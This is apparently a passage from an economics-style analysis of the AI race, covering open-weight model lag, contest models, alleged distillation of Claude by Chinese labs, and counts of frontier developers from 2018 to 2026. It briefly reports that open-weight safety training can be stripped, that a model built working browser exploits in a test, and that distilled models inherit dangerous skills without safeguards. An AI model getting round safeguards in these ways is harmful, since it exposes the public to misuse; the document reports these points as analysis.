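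Estimates of how far open models lag in hacking skills also depend on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Barry tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

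*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, based on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between the first release of a closed model that scored as high and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open model, but it was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so release-day figures make open models look closer than Epoch AI's daily average does.

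| Estimate | Measured on | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 to 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 (6 if ties don't count) |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
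| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 |

In some models of the race, it hardly matters which row is right. If a one-year lead gives odds of 2.5 to 1, as in Gan's model, a follower four months behind three tied leaders would win 20% of the time, and one ten months behind would win 14%. The effective number of contestants would be 3.9 with the shorter lag and 3.7 with the longer one. Whether the follower can win at all makes a bigger difference, and that can't be determined from a lag measured at one date.

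### Kimi K3 and the move to closed release

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and by far the largest open-weight model. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that the selection included no cyber tests or serious mathematics. In Epoch AI's first tests, K3 did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

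By scaling01's estimates, K3's lag was under two months on Artificial Analysis's main index and about five months on Epoch AI's. Raschka, using a different Artificial Analysis index and dating K3 from the release of its weights, gets 95 days. Moonshot had scheduled that release for about two weeks after the launch, and until then K3 was in effect a closed model. scaling01 also fitted trend lines to all the leading Chinese and American models, so that the result would depend less on who had released a model most recently. The trend lines put China 2.9 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 6.1 months behind on Epoch AI's.

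Some Chinese developers no longer publish the weights of their best models. Epoch AI's May 2026 table of models lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through an online service. Alibaba made this change gradually, keeping Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 but publishing the weights of a large Qwen3 model that July. The start-up 01.AI made the same change earlier, publishing the weights of Yi-34B in November 2023 and keeping Yi-Large closed in May 2024. Moonshot and Zhipu were still publishing the weights of their best models in 2026.

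Meta made the same move in the United States. Its Llama models once led the open-weight field, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, against 152 for Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same month. A count of open-weight followers therefore misses some followers, and the lag of the best open model does not measure how far behind Alibaba's or Meta's best model is.

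### Contestant, revenue taker or supplier

Three equal contestants in a lottery contest together spend 67% of the prize. An open-weight follower that is equally strong and could overtake them counts as a fourth contestant, raising total spending to 75%.

Now suppose that the follower has no chance of winning, but its free model reduces the winner's prize by a fifth. The three contestants then compete for 0.8V and spend a total of 0.8 × 2/3 = 53% of the original prize, which is what 2.1 equal contestants would spend without the follower. Spending falls by 13 percentage points, whereas someone who counted the follower as a fourth contestant would expect it to rise by eight.

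A developer can be a contestant and take revenue at once. Suppose that an equally strong newcomer joins n contestants and also shrinks the prize by a share s. Total spending stays the same if

(1 − s)·n/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/n,

which gives s = 1/n². With three contestants already in the race, the newcomer lowers total spending if it destroys more than 11% of the prize. With five, 4% is enough.

A developer can also be a supplier, whose free model lets someone else start nearer the front, and it may not be trying to win itself. Three contestants who each pay 1 per unit of effort keep out anyone whose cost is 1.5 or more, such as a start-up with a cost of 1.8. If building on published weights cuts the start-up's cost by a quarter, to 1.35, it enters, wins 7% of the time, and raises total spending to 71% of the prize's value.

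| Change to a race of three equal contestants | Lottery: total spending | All-pay auction: total on average |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 67% | 100% |
| Fourth equal contestant | 75% | 100% |
| Follower takes a fifth of the prize | 53% | 80% |
| Supplier lets in a weaker fourth contestant | 71% | 100% |

In the auction, only the follower that takes revenue makes any difference.

Suppliers matter more for danger than for spending. AISI notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. In models of the race where every developer adds its own hazard, a supplier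 also adds the hazards of everyone who builds on its weights, and nobody knows how many do.

### Whose revenue does a free model take?

The 53% figure depends on the free model hurting only the winner. In the earlier example, the winner earns $150 billion and each loser $50 billion, so the prize is $100 billion. If a free model takes $20 billion from the winner alone, the prize shrinks to $80 billion. If it takes $20 billion from every lab, the prize is still $100 billion and spending does not change. If it takes $5 billion from the winner and $25 billion from each loser, the prize grows to $120 billion. Three contestants would then spend $80 billion in total instead of $67 billion, more than if a fourth had joined.

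Gan's model has the same property, because the winner's prize comes on top of what each lab keeps whoever wins. If a follower takes a fifth of the winner's extra value, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 7.4%, and the share of computing power that labs put into research falls from half to roughly a third. If it takes a fifth of what each lab keeps regardless, the hurdle rises to 9.1% and the research share to more than three quarters. If it takes a fifth of both, the hurdle and the research share stay the same.

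A free model several months behind the front competes most directly with closed models of the same age, which suggests that trailing labs suffer most. But there is evidence that leaders suffer too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They report that observers fear models will become a commodity, which would wreck the leading labs' margins. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, argues that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

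The price difference is large. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

The followers' revenue is a poor measure of how much of the prize they destroy. If a leader halves its prices to keep customers who could switch to a free model, the customers gain and the follower may earn nothing. So we can't conclude from the small revenue of China's leading AI firms that the prize is nearly intact.

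### What if every lab published everything?

Gan examines the extreme case, in which all labs publish their capability findings immediately. In the model, this removes the incentive to race.

All labs then work from one shared frontier, whose speed depends on their average research share. Suppose one of three labs raises its research share by three percentage points. The average rises by one point, and all three labs arrive earlier by the same amount. The lab gains no head start, so its chance of winning is still one in three. With separate frontiers, the same increase would have improved its chance.

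The extra research also adds hazard. When each lab has its own frontier, it gets all the time its research saves but counts only a third of the hazard. With a shared frontier, its research has a third of the effect on both the arrival date and the industry's hazard. These equal reductions cancel out, so the lab weighs time against hazard exactly as the whole industry would, and its hurdle falls from 8.3% to the discount rate, 0.25%.

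In Gan's scenario, the average research share falls from 50% to 0.06%, the same as under a common rule for all labs. Takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. If labs kept separate frontiers and only the contest for the prize were removed, the average research share would be 0.33% and the chance of catastrophe 12%.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. If labs publish late, each has a head start until it publishes, and part of the contest returns. With a four-month delay, a lab could get up to four months ahead of two equally advanced rivals, which by Gan's odds formula would raise its chance of winning from 33% to 40%. Labs can also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again, and nothing in the model forces them to share it. Finally, the model leaves out foreign rivals, which could use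 published findings without publishing their own.

Followers' releases are further still from the ideal case. Kimi K3's weights came out months after the closed labs had reached the same level, so those labs could learn little from them about getting further ahead. Weights also reveal less than findings, since they don't include the training data or the failed experiments. As long as the leaders keep their work private, Gan's result gives no reason to expect Moonshot's releases to slow OpenAI down. If they do, it is more likely because they make winning less valuable.

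### Which role does a developer play?

A developer can be a contestant, a revenue taker and a supplier at once, and each role affects a different part of a contest model. It is a contestant, and adds to the number of contestants n, if there is a plausible date on which it would take the lead, judged on tests it did not choose. It takes revenue, and changes the prize V, if the leaders would earn more without it, which should show up as price cuts or departing customers. It is a supplier, and lowers other developers' costs, if they use its weights to build models they could not otherwise have afforded.

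Moonshot is the hardest case. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01's trend lines show it overtaking Anthropic in February 2027. On Epoch AI's index, they show Moonshot gaining 13.8 points a year and Anthropic at least 18.1, so on that trend Moonshot never catches up. Epoch AI's index is the better guide to general ability because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is. Moonshot should therefore get a reduced weight in a lottery, where a weaker contestant can still win, and no weight in an all-pay auction.

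It probably also takes revenue, if Cloutier and colleagues are right about what K3 can do. They note that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. The two figures come from different months and measure tokens rather than revenue, but they show that use of open models is no longer marginal.

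Alibaba's best models are now closed, so other developers can build only on its older ones. Closing them did not bring Alibaba any nearer the front, and it does not look like a contestant for the lead. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149 on Epoch AI's index in March 2026, a point below GPT-5, which was almost eight months older. Alibaba can still take revenue by selling access to its models.

Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Raschka calculates that Ergo was then 175 days behind the closed frontier, ahead of every other American open-weight model but three months behind the best Chinese one. Under a rule that admits every developer within six months of the leader, Amazon would count as a contestant on the day of release and drop out about a week later. Amazon is better described as a supplier, especially to companies that cannot or will not use Chinese models. It can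 earn money by renting out the computers that run Ergo. But it also owns 14.6% of Anthropic, so if Ergo draws customers away from Claude, Amazon bears about a seventh of Anthropic's lost profit.

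## Does a developer that distils a rival's models count?

Other developers build on Moonshot's weights, but Moonshot may also have relied on other developers' work. In September 2026, three American agencies said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When a developer trains on a rival's outputs, its strength depends partly on the rival's decisions. Whether to count such a developer depends on how near the frontier it would be without the rival.

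### What a distiller saves

A distiller can ask a stronger model for finished answers, written-out reasoning, or grades for its own model's answers. It trains its model to imitate the stronger model's answers and reasoning, and uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Distilling a rival's models saves the cost of paying experts to write examples. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, suspects in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese labs prefer distillation mainly because organising people is slow and expensive. Distillation also saves computing power, because the rival's chips generate the data.

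A developer that distils a rival's models still bears most of the other costs. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. The developer still has to pretrain its own. In reinforcement learning, the model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power.

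A follower could also run fewer experiments, since the leaders have already shown which approaches work. It could then put more of its research computing power into final training runs. Epoch AI found some support for this at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, but not at Zhipu.

Labs also distil their own models. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Toner. This raises no counting problem, because one company pays for both models. Self-distillation also shows how much a student can learn when its developer has full access to the teacher. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a distilled version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and puts them at 160 and 161 on Epoch AI's index.

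A developer distilling a rival's model has less information than one distilling its own. In the original technique, the student model learns the probability that the teacher model gives to every possible output, and commercial services don't reveal those probabilities.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It published much larger figures in September (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

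| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
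| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

These figures are not counts of training examples. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies.

The American government made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, called distillation the "critical core" of their model development,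 and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Some of the details don't fit the release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of those models. The claim about Kimi K3 is possible, but Fable 5 had been available for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs late in training, but it could hardly have used them to pretrain a model as large as K3. In its September report, Anthropic describes only one attempt to distil Fable, which Zhipu made and then abandoned.

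DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. It told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which could include text written by other AI systems.

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the industry expert Tian Feng accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation was common across the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper.

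Only Anthropic has the records, so outsiders can't check the number of exchanges. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it supports. But the main disagreement is over how much the exchanges helped, which the records don't show.

### How much does distillation contribute?

Anthropic says the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up. She told the senators that public information does not show how large a role distillation plays.

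Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, made the most detailed independent estimate in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens and would have considered 200 billion reasonable. That much data could have noticeably improved the Chinese models, but Lambert did not consider it "a crucial factor". DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seemed negligible.

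The September figures weaken this argument. In two weeks in July, DeepSeek had 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported in February. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though much of that text may not have been used for training. Lambert's other argument, that developers need their own computing power for reinforcement learning, does not depend on these numbers. The Zyphra researcher agrees, describing distilled data as mostly a way to get a model started before reinforcement learning produces the large gains.

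By scaling01's measurements, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, which might be indirect evidence of large-scale distillation. But scaling01 lists other explanations that also fit, including that catching up is easier than leading and that labs train for popular tests.

Experiments show how much a student can learn, though only with small models:

- In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a model with three billion parameters on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Its score on school maths problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it trained on questions and answers alone. On harder competition problems it reached only 12% to 16%, and questions and answers alone already gave 11%.
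- *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) covers even smaller models that summarise and classify text. Distillation closed 92% of the gap to the teacher on the length of summaries, but only 12% on their faithfulness to the source.
- In the experiments in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), some students scored lower after distillation than before it. A stronger teacher did not reliably produce a better student.

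Anthropic reports that its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the accused labs collected, but it does not say how large the gains were. The published experiments suggest that a distiller can copy a format or a routine skill quickly but acquires much less of the teacher's harder abilities. They can't show how much a model the size of Kimi K3 would gain.

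### A contest in which the leader's effort leaks

In the ordinary lottery, a rival's spending only hurts a contestant. Since the 1980s, economists have studied the opposite case, in which one firm's research also helps another. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, found that when more than half of each firm's research benefits the other, two firms that set their research budgets separately do less research than they would if they set them together. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that a firm needs to do its own research to make use of anyone else's.

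Both ideas fit a simple model of distillation. The leader puts in effort x and scores x. The follower puts in effort y and gains a fraction φ of the leader's score by distilling, so it scores φx + y. *Rec-Distill* (2026) provides some evidence for adding the two parts. In its experiments on models that recommend content to users, distillation raised the scores of both large and small students, and larger students kept their advantage. Students much smaller than their teacher learned less from it, so φ probably falls when a follower lacks computing power.

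The follower overtakes the leader when y is greater than (1 − φ)x. If the leader's score is 100 and φ is 0.5, the follower needs more than 50 units of its own effort. Because φ is below 1, a developer that only distils never overtakes the leader, however much it collects.

Now suppose that each unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the follower c, and that both want a prize worth V. In a lottery, each one's chance of winning is its share of the total score, D = (1 + φ)x + y. They add effort until

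V·y/D² = 1 for the leader, and V·x/D² = c for the follower.

Dividing one condition by the other gives y = x/c, so both spend the same amount of money, which is

cV/(1 + c(1 + φ))².

In an all-pay auction, the leader wins if x is greater than φx + y, that is, if (1 − φ)x is greater than y. It therefore competes as if each unit of effort cost it 1/(1 − φ) instead of 1. As in any such auction between two unequal contestants, total spending averages the lower cost divided by the higher one. The table shows the results when effort costs the follower four times as much as it costs the leader, with all amounts given as shares of the prize.

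| Fraction distilled (φ) | Lottery: leader's profit | Lottery: total spending | Auction: leader's profit | Auction: total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 22% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 44% | 12.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 11% | 0% | 40% |

Distillation lowers spending in the lottery because part of what the leader buys also helps its rival. In the auction, distillation raises spending at first because it gives a follower who had little chance of winning a better one. Once φ passes 0.75, overtaking costs the follower less than staying ahead costs the leader, so the distiller becomes more likely to win.

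The effective number of contestants is misleading here. At φ = 0.5, the leader's chance of winning the lottery is 57% instead of 80%, so the effective number rises from 1.5 to 2.0. Using that number in the formula for total spending would give 49% of the prize, three times the true figure.

A developer that only distils should not add to n. Suppose three equal leaders compete in a lottery and a distiller, with no effort of its own, always scores half their average. It wins one time in seven however much the leaders spend, so they compete as if the prize were a seventh smaller. Total spending falls from 67% to 57% of the prize. If the distiller counted as a fourth equal contestant, the formula would give 75%.

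### Should the leader restrict access?

At φ = 0.5, ending distillation would raise the leader's profit by 15% of the prize in the lottery and 25% in the auction. Total spending would double in the lottery but halve in the auction, so it isn't clear that protecting American models would calm the race. The leader also has less reason to block a strong rival than a weak one. If the follower's costs equalled the leader's, ending distillation at φ = 0.5 would raise the leader's profit in the lottery by only 1% of the prize, because the leader would also have to spend more.

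Toner points out that restricting access costs the leader sales and inconveniences honest customers. It also works poorly when only one leader does it. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on Fable after its safeguards interfered with the attempt to distil it, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. If a follower can switch to a model nearly as good, φ hardly changes, and the lab that restricted access has lost sales for little benefit.

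Keeping the best model private may better protect it from distillation. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. A distiller can learn only from models it can access, so if a lab waits four months to release a model, a distiller starts at least four months behind.

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, analyse the market after the leader has built its model. A rival can buy as many of the model's replies as it wants, but is assumed never to match its quality. Suppose users vary evenly in how much they care about quality, and a leader with quality 1 charges 0.5. With no rival, the leader serves half of them. By the paper's formulas, a distiller with half the quality would charge 0.125, leaving the leader with a quarter of users.

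In this market the distiller takes revenue but can never win. Sen and colleagues show that a large enough penalty stops distillation if the leader can detect it, though users lose the cheaper option. If the leader can't detect distillation, it can distil its own model and sell a cheap version that drives the rival out. But their analysis holds the leader's quality fixed, so it does not show how distillation would affect research spending.

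### The independence test

A developer counts as a contestant in its own right if it would stay near the frontier without access to its rivals' outputs. The test should allow about a year to adjust, since a lab that lost access could hire people to write examples. The Zyphra researcher thinks that China has enough experts to replace distilled data with data of the same quality, though it would cost more.

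Nobody can observe this directly, but there are several kinds of evidence. One is the scale of a developer's own training, which counts in Moonshot's favour because Kimi K3 is so large. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek released V4 late because it first tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips, which suggests that its own training caused the delay. MiniMax and Zhipu look weaker. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the two combined.

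New methods are also evidence, especially when rivals adopt them. In 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation, and other developers took it up. Results that a developer reaches before the rival it supposedly distilled are evidence too. Kimi K3 beat every other model, including Fable 5, in a contest for building attractive web pages, and matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. But a lab can train hard for a few visible tasks, and K3 did much worse on difficult mathematics.

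ByteDance is a rare point of comparison because its founder reportedly banned distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. ByteDance is not among the companies that Anthropic or the American agencies accused. If it keeps up with the accused labs, distillation is probably not essential. This would be weak evidence, however, because ByteDance is only one company and also differs from the others in money and chips.

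| Developer | Signs of independence | Signs of dependence | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Very large pretraining run; ahead on some tasks | 23 million exchanges in three months | Contestant with reduced weight |
| DeepSeek | Own methods that others use | 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks | Contestant with reduced weight |
| MiniMax | Few | Little computing power; moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Revenue taker |
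| ByteDance | Reported ban on distilling rivals | None alleged | Contestant if its models are good enough |

Developers that both distil and innovate, as Moonshot and DeepSeek seem to do, are the hard cases. Leaving them out would ignore their own work, but giving them full weight would also credit them with the leaders' work. A reasonable compromise is to weight them by how far behind they would be without access to the leaders' models. At the odds in Gan's model, a few extra months of lag lower a follower's chance of winning by only a few percentage points, so even large uncertainty about distillation makes little difference there.

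The same rule applies to American developers that learn from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, an American lab, pretrained its Inkling model itself but used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at the start of fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot publishes its weights, so Thinking Machines could keep using K2.5 whatever Moonshot did next.

A developer that distils a rival's models should keep its full weight in race models where each developer adds its own hazard. Anthropic found that a model distilled from Claude can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the exchanges it was trained on barely touch on those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over.

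The American measures of November 2026 may provide a better test, because they cover distillation. But they also cover chips, so if Chinese labs fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is restricted access to rivals' outputs or to chips.

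## How did the number of frontier-capable developers change from 2018 to 2026?

OpenAI had few close rivals from the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020 until early 2024. By the end of 2024, six developers, including OpenAI, had a model at least as good as the best one of six months earlier. That number fell to three at the end of 2025 and was four in August 2026. If the allowed lag is a year instead, the count is two at the end of 2023, nine at the end of 2024 and 11 in August 2026.

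The table below applies four rules:

- **Within a year.** The developer's best model scores at least as high as the best model anyone had a year earlier.
- **Within six months.** The same rule with a lag of six months.
- **Compute.** The developer has trained a model above a level that rises with the frontier. The level is 10^23 FLOP up to 2020 and a tenth of the largest known training run after that.
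- **States.** The number of countries that are home to at least one developer within a year of the leader (before 2021, to one that passes the compute rule).

The scores come from the tables behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores for 2021 to 2023 come from an older version that also covers models from before GPT-4. Google and DeepMind count as one American company, and partners in a joint model count as one developer.

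| Date | Within a year | Within six months | Compute | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | no scores | no scores | 1 | 1 |
| End of 2019 | no scores | no scores | 1 | 1 |
| End of 2020 | no scores | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| End of 2021 | 2 | 2 | no data | 1 |
| End of 2022 | 3 | 1 | no data | 1 |
| End of 2023 | 2 | 1 | 3 or more | 1 |
| End of 2024 | 9 | 6 | no data | 3 |
| End of 2025 | 8 | 3 | 5 (mid-year) | 2 |
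| 2 August 2026 | 11 | 4 | no data | 2 |
| 5 December 2026 | 8 or more | 3 to 6 | no data | 2 |

The compute column has gaps because most leading developers stopped publishing how much compute they used.

### One leader, 2018 to 2023

The first two models above 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. DeepMind published both in 2017, and Rahman and colleagues note that these models took more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Nobody published another model on that scale until 2020. The compute rule therefore gives one developer for 2018 and 2019, but this count is of little use for language models because AlphaGo could not generate text.

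Language models were much smaller in those years. OpenAI published GPT in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019, both trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, and Google, Facebook and Nvidia trained similar models. No common set of test scores covers them all.

In 2020, Google's chatbot Meena and OpenAI's GPT-3 both passed 10^23 FLOP. Sources give different counts of the models that had reached that level by then. The summary by Rahman and colleagues gives 11 for 2020, but their text gives two for that year, or four in total with the two Go models. Epoch AI's later *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) gives five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, so the 11 looks like a mistake. The fifth model could add a third developer to the table's count of two.

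The first models to follow GPT-3 appeared in 2021, including Jurassic-1 from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, Gopher from DeepMind, and GLaM from Google. GPT-3 has no directly comparable score, but InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, scored 104.6 in January 2022. Gopher scored 104.0 and GLaM 109.0. Megatron-Turing NLG, a joint project of Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 110.0 the same month as InstructGPT.

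Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia did not release these models, so customers who wanted a model of this quality mostly went to OpenAI. A lab can compete without releasing anything, so the table counts unreleased models for 2021 and 2022. Even with those included, OpenAI pulled ahead in March 2022 with GPT-3.5, which scored 118.6. Google's PaLM followed three weeks later with 114.6.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and scored 126. At the end of that year, Anthropic was the only other developer ahead of GPT-3.5, with Claude 2 at 119. Mistral's Mixtral scored 0.4 points below GPT-3.5, well inside the margin of error. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro was further behind, and the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra has no score, so the count of two for 2023 may be one too low. Bogaart and colleagues note that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over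 three months.

### How long it took to catch up

Anthropic was the first to match GPT-4, with Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Google followed in May, then Meta and Mistral on consecutive days in July, and Alibaba in September. In December, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all passed GPT-4's score within two weeks of each other. Other developers took less time to match two later record-setting models, as the table shows.

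| Model to match | First rival | Third | Fifth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 11.5 months (Anthropic) | 16 (Meta) | 18 (Alibaba) | 21 (xAI or Microsoft) |
| o1, December 2024 | 3.4 months (Google) | 6.7 (xAI) | 9.4 (DeepSeek) | 12.2 (Zhipu) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.4 months (Google) | 6.4 (xAI) | 8.0 (Meta) | 9.4 (Alibaba) |

The dates are approximate. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of about nine points, so a developer that seems to have needed 18 months may have needed 14. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell 0.03 points short of GPT-5 in November 2025, and Anthropic did not pass it until February 2026. Such errors are too small to explain the difference between the first row and the other two.

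Seven rivals had matched GPT-5 within ten months of its release, and nine within a year. Most were never close to the lead, because OpenAI and Google had better models by then. Eighteen models set a new record on the index between March 2023 and August 2026. OpenAI built 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. OpenAI held first place on about 82% of the days in that period.

According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, Google then became the leading lab, and Anthropic had taken the lead by the spring of 2026. On the index, however, OpenAI led for nearly all of that period. Anthropic's spring lead was largely with business customers, and the company reached the top of the index only in June, with Claude Fable 5.

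### Entries and exits

Observers noticed at the time that the field widened in 2024. Scientific American (2025) quotes that year's AI Index from Stanford University, which called the frontier "increasingly competitive — and increasingly crowded". The next table shows when each developer was within six months of the leader, from GPT-4's release to 2 August 2026. It ignores gaps of under two months.

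| Developer | Within six months of the leader |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Throughout |
| Anthropic | July to September 2023; from February 2024 |
| Google | May 2024 to June 2026 |
| Meta | July to December 2024; April to May 2026 |
| Mistral | July to October 2024 |
| Alibaba | September 2024 to October 2025; from May 2026 |
| xAI | December 2024 to October 2025; February to May 2026 |
| Microsoft | December 2024 to March 2025 |
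| DeepSeek | December 2024 to June 2025; September to October 2025 |
| Moonshot | January to February 2026; April to May 2026; from July 2026 |
| Zhipu | April to May 2026 |

Microsoft qualified only through Phi-4, a small research model, which is a weak reason to call it a contestant. ByteDance, one of the strongest Chinese developers, is missing because Epoch AI's table has no score for it.

Several companies left the race altogether:

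- **Inflection**, which was in the compute count for the end of 2023, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.
- **Adept**, a start-up that built AI agents, lost its founders to Amazon in June 2024.
- **Character.AI**, a chatbot company, lost its founders to Google in August 2024.

Neither Adept nor Character.AI has a model on the index, so their departures do not change any count in the table. They matter for an economic model with free entry because they show that some start-ups decided the race was no longer worth the cost.

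Other developers dropped away with less publicity. 01.AI's Yi-34B came within two points of GPT-3.5 in November 2023, but the company's last scored model dates from March 2024. Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published in September 2023, was still the largest downloadable model by training compute the following spring. The institute's last scored model came out in May 2024. The last scored model from Stability AI, a British start-up, dates from July 2023. Some of these developers may have released later models that Epoch AI did not test.

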